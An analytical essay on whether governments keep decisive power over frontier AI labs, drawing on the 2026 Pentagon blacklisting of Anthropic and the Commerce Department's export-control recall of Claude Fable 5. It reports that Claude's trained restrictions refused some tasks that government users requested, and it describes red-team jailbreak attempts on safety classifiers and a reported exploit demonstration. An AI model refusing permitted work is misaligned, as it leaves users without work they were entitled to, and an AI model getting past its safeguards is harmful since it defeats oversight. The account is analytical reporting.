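# Whether national governments stay decisive during and after the transition to transformative AI

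## What it would mean for a government to stay decisive

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and on power is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Programs that could take over most of a country's office work would be transformative, however they worked inside. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock use nearly the same definition in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on how governments should prepare, and they assume a real possibility that such systems will arrive within ten years. Other writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually to mean a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks.

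The transition is the years in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most economically and militarily important work. In bookkeeping, it would run from software that catches a clerk's mistakes to software that keeps the accounts without a clerk. A government that keeps its power during those years could still lose it afterwards. A government can stop a company today partly because it can tax wages and because officials and soldiers carry out its orders, and some of those conditions may no longer hold after the transition.

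An actor is decisive if its choice changes the outcome on an important matter, even against the wishes of the others involved. A town planning board is decisive when it refuses a permit and the house is not built, even though the owner, the builder and the bank all want it. Wealth, fame or a part in the discussions is not enough to make an actor decisive.

Leverage is a government's means of getting a company or another state to do what it otherwise would not. A city can make a restaurant clean its kitchen by threatening to withdraw its licence. A school that buys most of a baker's bread also has leverage over the baker, even without legal authority. Governments have both legal and commercial leverage over frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. The labs can also have leverage over governments, since an army that plans its operations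 with one company's model cannot easily do without that company.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether governments will "stay in control of AI" may be asking whether states can make AI companies obey them during the transition. They may instead be asking whether states will survive as institutions, with courts, taxes, borders and armies that still function. Or they may be worried about whether citizens will still control the states that rule them.

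A government can control technology companies without being controlled by its citizens. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, writes that there is little question that China's Communist Party is in command of the country's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from its own. That is strong evidence that the state controls the companies, but it doesn't show that citizens control the state. A democracy could have the opposite problem if it held fair elections but AI labs ignored the elected government. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) separates a state's ability to govern from its legitimacy, meaning its basis for justifying its authority. It calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence".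 Citizens could also lose control of a state without a coup or any company defying the government, as AI replaces the work that states and economies need from people. Some researchers call this loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

"The government" is also a loose term. In the United States, the president can issue an order, Congress can refuse to fund it, and a judge can suspend it. The armed forces may want to keep using a product that another department distrusts, and a county board can reject a building that all federal officials want. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that decades of accumulating veto points have hobbled the American state, and that people often see unilateral executive action as the solution.

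Judging whether a government stays decisive requires distinguishing the state from its current leader. If a company defeats a presidential order in court, the president has lost, but the state has not obviously lost, because the company needed a ruling from one of the state's own judges. The state would more clearly have lost if the company ignored both the order and a ruling upholding it.

### The argument that states will take control

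Seth Herd, who writes on AI safety, argued in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) that governments will want to control AGI and will have ample power to do so, at least within their own borders.

Herd argues that governments will have a motive to act because states exist in large part to look after national security. A system that could invent new technologies, including weapons, faster than people can would upset the balance of power more than any earlier military technology, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons. Herd also argues that officials will see this coming. AI has improved fairly steadily, so the evidence will accumulate, and national security staff will probably notice before elected politicians do. Officials will then be able to use existing law, since export rules for technology with military uses look broad enough to threaten a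 lab with prosecution. Governments also make new law quickly when they believe they are in a crisis.

Control can also start small. Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading lab and asking, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. These visits could grow into steering the labs, and then into partial or full command of them, without any single act of nationalization. Soft nationalization, in which state control grows through many separate measures without a change of ownership, is a more official version of the same idea. A lab might hide its progress or fight in court, but Herd thinks neither would work, since the lab's staff and leaders live under the government's jurisdiction. Only a very fast jump in capability would let a lab escape a government determined to control it.

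The legal step is the weakest. Herd claims no expertise in law and relied on two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, to list usable statutes. Even if a statute sounds broad, a court might not uphold its use against an AI company. Herd's own doubts are mostly about timing. State control limits the spread of AGI only if a state takes control while few projects are close to building it. If research in many countries reaches a similar level, all of their governments have to coordinate, and limiting the spread gets harder still if AGI turns out to need little computing power. Herd cites a mixed historical record. The American government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography.

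Herd also leaves open whether state control would be good. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances of reckless or malicious use, but state control would concentrate power in few hands, and the United States and China might race each other with less care than companies do. The argument best supports the prediction that governments will try to take control, and gives much less reason to expect that they will try early enough.

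### Companies as powers in their own right

In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer summarised his thesis of a "technopolar" world, in which a handful of technology firms compete with states for geopolitical influence. His main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. The companies acted on their own, while Congress and the courts, in Bremmer's telling, were powerless to respond. Older corporate giants such as the East India Company also shaped world politics, but they worked in physical space and through governments, whereas digital companies own the space where people now spend much of their lives and write its rules.

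Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard University, replied within weeks. In the passages that the Boston Global Forum reprinted from *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he pointed out that governments gave companies their limited liability and legal personhood. The Chinese technology company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales. States also hold the legitimate use of force. Walt wrote, "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional", a line Matthew Clifford quotes in the newsletter *Thoughts in Between*.

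The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Bremmer granted that states have leverage over the companies because they control the territory where the servers, data centres, money and people are located. He wrote that a state's ability and willingness to use that leverage depend on its capabilities, constraints and politics, and he did not expect states to give way without a fight. Frontier AI supports Walt's case in one respect, since training a leading model takes enormous amounts of chips, buildings and electricity at sites that states can locate. It weakens his case in another, since a trained model consists of numbers, called its weights, and states cannot remove these from circulation once a developer has published them.

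Bremmer gave a better example four years later in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025). He describes how Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. Ukraine asked for coverage to extend to Crimea so that its sea drones could strike Russian naval assets. Musk refused for fear of escalation, and Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk meets the definition of a decisive actor here because his private choice altered a military operation against the wishes of a government at war.

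Yet Bremmer also recorded movement in the other direction, as the United States banned exports of advanced chips and the Chinese state reined in its technology sector completely. He now describes a hybrid in which company and state power fuse in the United States, while the party-state directs firms in China. He ends by asking whether open societies can survive the fusion, which shifts the question from control of companies to the effect on citizens.

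Segal applies the same reasoning to AI and describes the frontier labs as both indispensable partners for states and "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The labs also understand their models better than regulators do, so a breakthrough can catch a government unprepared. Labs could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over taxes.

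The spending figures matter less than they seem to, because they show who builds AI, and governments have long given orders to industries they did not fund. The gap in knowledge is more serious, because a government cannot use its powers to respond to something it does not know has happened.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the contest will take this dramatic form. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity was. Narayanan repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that they both regard AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They dispute the predicted speed of the change and the claim that AI will escape human control.

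"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products by organisations. Adoption is slow even when invention is fast. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners had redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around the production line. If AI spreads in the same way, legislatures and regulators have decades to adapt.

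Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A very capable system need not have much power over the world, and people can limit what it gets through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Ordinary regulation does some of this already. The self-driving company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind. On this view, a government stays decisive over AI in much the same way it already is over cars and aircraft.

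The original essay explicitly leaves out military AI, the area in which Herd expects states to take the most interest. The argument from slow adoption also applies much better to jobs than to attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change their workflows. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, accepts their economics but thinks that AI's unforeseen capabilities may justify extraordinary measures, such as bans on the release of dangerous models.

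Their reply also partly answers Herd. Nuclear controls could work because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and determined rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government that tried to stop the spread would have to keep claiming more intrusive powers. They would rather it invested in resilience, meaning the capacity of hospitals, power grids and the like to withstand attacks and recover from them. But resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the federal government is not known for competence at these.

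Narayanan said in July 2026 that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but still expects no sudden leap from a lab result to mass unemployment. The condition matters a great deal for governments, because trust in ordinary institutions is largely trust that they will have time to act, and Herd's doubts about state control also concern whether there will be enough time.

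### What to ask of each case

We can ask four questions to judge a particular attempt by a government to use its power over AI.

One test of whether a government stays decisive is whether it learns of dangers in time to act. Winter and Bullock describe why this is difficult. A government that acts early does so with poor information and may lock in bad rules, while one that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance, because competent institutions take years to build.

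One question is whether the government had the legal power to act. A threat without a firm basis in law can work, but it may do so only until someone goes to court.

One test of whether a government is decisive is whether companies and other states obey it, but they can appear to obey when they haven't. Engin and colleagues observe that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has been.

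Whether a government stays decisive depends partly on whether the results of its decisions last and match its aims. Everyone at home may obey a strict rule that still achieves nothing because it drives AI work abroad.

The American attempt to restrict encryption software, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount it, shows that a government can understand a technology and have legal power over it, yet get only patchy obedience and no lasting result. Officials knew what the software could do and feared that criminals would use it to communicate beyond the reach of the police. They restricted it through export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes abroad. A programmer released encryption software anyway, and the government opened a criminal investigation. Court rulings and the executive's own decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the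 basis of online banking and commerce.

Most of the evidence on AI comes from the United States, because most frontier labs are there. According to Segal, the country produced forty notable models in 2024, compared with fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, compared with 15 percent for China. The US government can send officials directly to the labs. Most other governments have to bargain with companies outside their borders, whose data centres are often abroad too, so success by the US government is weak evidence that they could do the same.

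## The government as customer: the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In 2026, the US government tried to use its commercial leverage over Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, during the company's dispute with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused two uses. The president and the defense secretary then tried to bar the company from all federal work and from any business with military contractors.

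### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into use across the department.

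Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways the public could not. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and strikes a target by itself.

The dispute began in autumn 2025 over plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's abilities in mind and that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably.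 Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain federal systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

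The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred any company doing business with the US military from doing any business with Anthropic. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal papers the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about its latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

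### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Congress passed it after concluding in 2010 that the global trade in information technology left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from purchases for those systems, whether the supplier sells directly or through another contractor. It doesn't let the secretary control what other departments buy or make a contractor drop the supplier in unrelated work. A company can challenge the finding in an ordinary federal trial court, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco.

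Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas explained how it works in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The head of an agency can bar the agency's contracts with a supplier, and also subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The supply chain risk can come from "any person", with no mention of an adversary, and includes manipulating a product's design or operation to disrupt or deny its use. The agency must normally warn the supplier and hear its answer first, but it can postpone these steps in an urgent case. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review these decisions, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there. It filed both cases on 9 March.

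Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic went further than either statute. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law supported it.

### How the courts came to opposite conclusions

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the case proceeds. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

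Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

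On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Under the test she applied, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. If it does, the government must show that it would have taken the same action without the speech. Much of the evidence on motive came from Michael's memo, in which he had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

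The government replied that it would have taken the same measures over Anthropic's refusal of the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this because both limits had been in force for two years, during which officials cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. In her view, Section 3252 did not fit the facts because it deals with covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

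Michael had also misunderstood the product. He warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once it hands over a finished model it cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are opaque. The Pentagon had been a customer for about two years by then, yet the main risk in its formal case did not exist. The officials in charge evidently still did not understand how the technology worked, which is discouraging if governments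 are to spot real dangers in time.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the designation. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

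The judges disagreed about the meaning of a few verbs in the statute. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by Burke Kappler of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains their reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under these definitions, neither word requires bad intent, so the test became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute and its history in Congress as a defence against hostile actors who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

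The two courts disagree partly because only one of the statutes, section 3252, requires an adversary. The judges also disagreed about what had happened. One refusal that the government cited before Lin occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government's evidence before Lin about the operation abroad was a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

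The majority's best point is that a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse one in the field without any action by Anthropic, leaving a commander with a tool that doesn't work, whatever the motive. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao both dwelt on how unpredictable such models are, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this concern about reliability applies to every model whose developer has trained it to refuse anything. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to test models rigorously before using them, but a weaker reason to single out one supplier.

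Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, framed the Pentagon's case as a matter of authority. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That is a serious argument for refusing to contract with Anthropic. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its supplier, and the legal dispute was over what else it could do to the company.

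On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Kevin Frazier, a contributor to the legal publication Lawfare, supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress had described different threats. Samuel Morse expects the full court to agree to the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), he cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The case was still open in November. Lin's judgment may not be final either, since the government was expected to appeal, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

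For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's judgment stops the Pentagon from enforcing the wider boycott, and civilian agencies do not have to obey the president's ban. Some companies may go further than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

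### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon changed Anthropic's terms mostly through ordinary bargaining, in which the company gave up most of its restrictions. Anthropic kept the last two despite the ultimatum and the blacklisting. Reuters's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company still expressed confidence in its position after the September ruling.

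In practice, those two limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with Claude, so officials could have broken the policy without the company noticing. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The dispute was over who writes the rules for military AI, and the Pentagon wanted formal authority as well as practical control.

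Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Under Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract had to permit any lawful use, so if the Pentagon followed the order, OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. The deal apparently also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked to the press. Amodei was an angry competitor writing on the day of the break, so the memo is poor evidence of how much protection the layer gives. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

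The Pentagon therefore had the final say over its own supplies, and Anthropic over what it would sell. The Pentagon probably got its way on the question that mattered most to both: whether the US military can use a leading AI model for lawful surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal could have changed that only if the other leading labs had refused too.

Given the sums involved, the government's buying power looks smaller than it does at first. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its revenue by several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Most of that loss would come from other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with fears about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet Hegseth's ban on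 contractors, the order that threatened those customers most directly, had no basis in law.

A threat like that can do harm before a court removes it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions. The government's lawyers pointed to reports that the company's revenue was growing in April and June, but Lin gave those reports little weight because the injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

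### How much the military needed Claude

Many civilian offices could do without Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days, and Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in calling its product a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it. The delay could still make sense if removing a tool during a conflict was more dangerous than keeping it. The delay also suggests that the military relied on Claude enough to need time to replace it, and that officials believed they could do so within months.

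The Pentagon may have cut ties with Anthropic more slowly than planned. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude soon after the designation. But in the San Francisco case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her injunction.

Anthropic then built a new model, Mythos, that officials wanted. On 7 April it announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, having already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in two courts.

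Lin inferred from this that the government did not really fear sabotage, since nobody would seek out a suspected saboteur for sensitive work. Michael's email of 4 March supports this inference, as does the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. The contacts are also consistent with different parts of the government having different aims. Hegseth was making a public example of Anthropic while Michael was trying to close a deal with it, and security agencies wanted the best available tool for finding software vulnerabilities. A lab that offers something valuable can keep allies in one part of a government while another part punishes it.

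Labs can reasonably conclude that the state is able to punish any of them. Within a few days, two officials put a leading American company's federal business in doubt, and most of the four-page justification came afterwards. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon will not have to prove that a supplier meant any harm, and every lab that trains its models to refuse some requests will be exposed to similar punishment. A lab's managers might give way in the next negotiation to avoid a fight, even one they expected to win in court.

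There is also strong evidence that the state needs the labs, though it shows a need for labs in general more than for Anthropic. The Pentagon did not try to build its own replacement for Claude. It turned to another private company, and other officials came back to Anthropic within weeks. The government could punish one lab because it had others to buy from. If one lab pulled far ahead of its rivals, or if all the leading labs refused the same use, the government would have little leverage as a customer. It would have to fall back on its legal powers, such as the export controls that Washington used against Anthropic in June 2026.

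## Control over release: the recall of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company switched off its two newest AI models, released three days earlier, for every customer in the world. No statute required American companies to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that expressly avoided creating such a rule. The department relied instead on export controls, which it had never applied to the use of an AI model.

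### A voluntary scheme

Trump had meant to sign a broader order on 21 May. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, apparently after calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order he did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models that are unusually good at attacking or defending computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and can let officials help select those partners. The public may wait longer than the partners for access.

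Trump also specified that the order does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks had secured that disclaimer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He associates licensing with regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies control the rules that bind them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies developers' ability to stay out of a voluntary scheme as one of the gaps. But Anthropic already had a partnership with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release.

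### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had introduced the first Mythos in April for the same purpose.

Fable's most important protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer when a user seems to be asking for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got past them would probably still obtain nothing dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers took part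 in thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

Another company then claimed that it had jailbroken the model. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, failed, and turned to export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing them arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that later sued for related records. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's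 *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company did not comply.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans, whom Lutnick had not restricted. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It meant that American customers felt the order's effects at once. Still, although Anthropic had spent the spring fighting the Pentagon in court, it obeyed this order the same evening and made its arguments afterwards.

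### Two accounts of the flaw

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with the government's, as given by Sacks. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. The partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

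On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already public and that other companies' models could also find. The company argued that new releases would stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size.

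Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Fable had identified several vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

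If that comparison is right, the recall denied attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product's defences, and tested only what Amazon had reported. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else the same method might unlock, because Anthropic describes the unrestricted model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

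The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. This is a better argument for delay than Amazon's finding of one narrow jailbreak, because it doesn't depend on how serious that jailbreak was. But it applied equally before the launch, when the government was already helping to test the safeguards.

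### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The legal argument starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover knowledge as well as objects, so an engineer who emails controlled designs abroad may need a licence, just as a factory does when it ships a controlled machine.

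Under the deemed-export rule, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If the engineer shows the designs to a French colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to France. This is how an export order could apply to foreign users inside the United States and to Anthropic's own researchers.

A federal agency that wants to change its rules normally publishes a draft and invites comments, which takes months. BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for certain transactions. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had not used one to cover every foreign person worldwide.

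Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm writes that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis, but that nobody had used it before to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

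The hardest legal question is whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export at all. When someone in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send only the answer to Canada, and the model's weights never leave the company's control. BIS wrote in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export as long as the provider hands over no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked it.

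Rozenshtein outlines a reply the government could make. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user in Toronto, the code could be the export. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, which most users were not requesting. To justify cutting off everyone, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not be relied on to block dangerous answers, a point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

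Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, before the legal question was settled. The legal uncertainty had not weakened the order, because Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution to find out whether it was valid, and the government needed it to hold for only a few weeks.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

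Lutnick relented in stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The list covered more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department removed all the controls, and was back on sale on 1 July.

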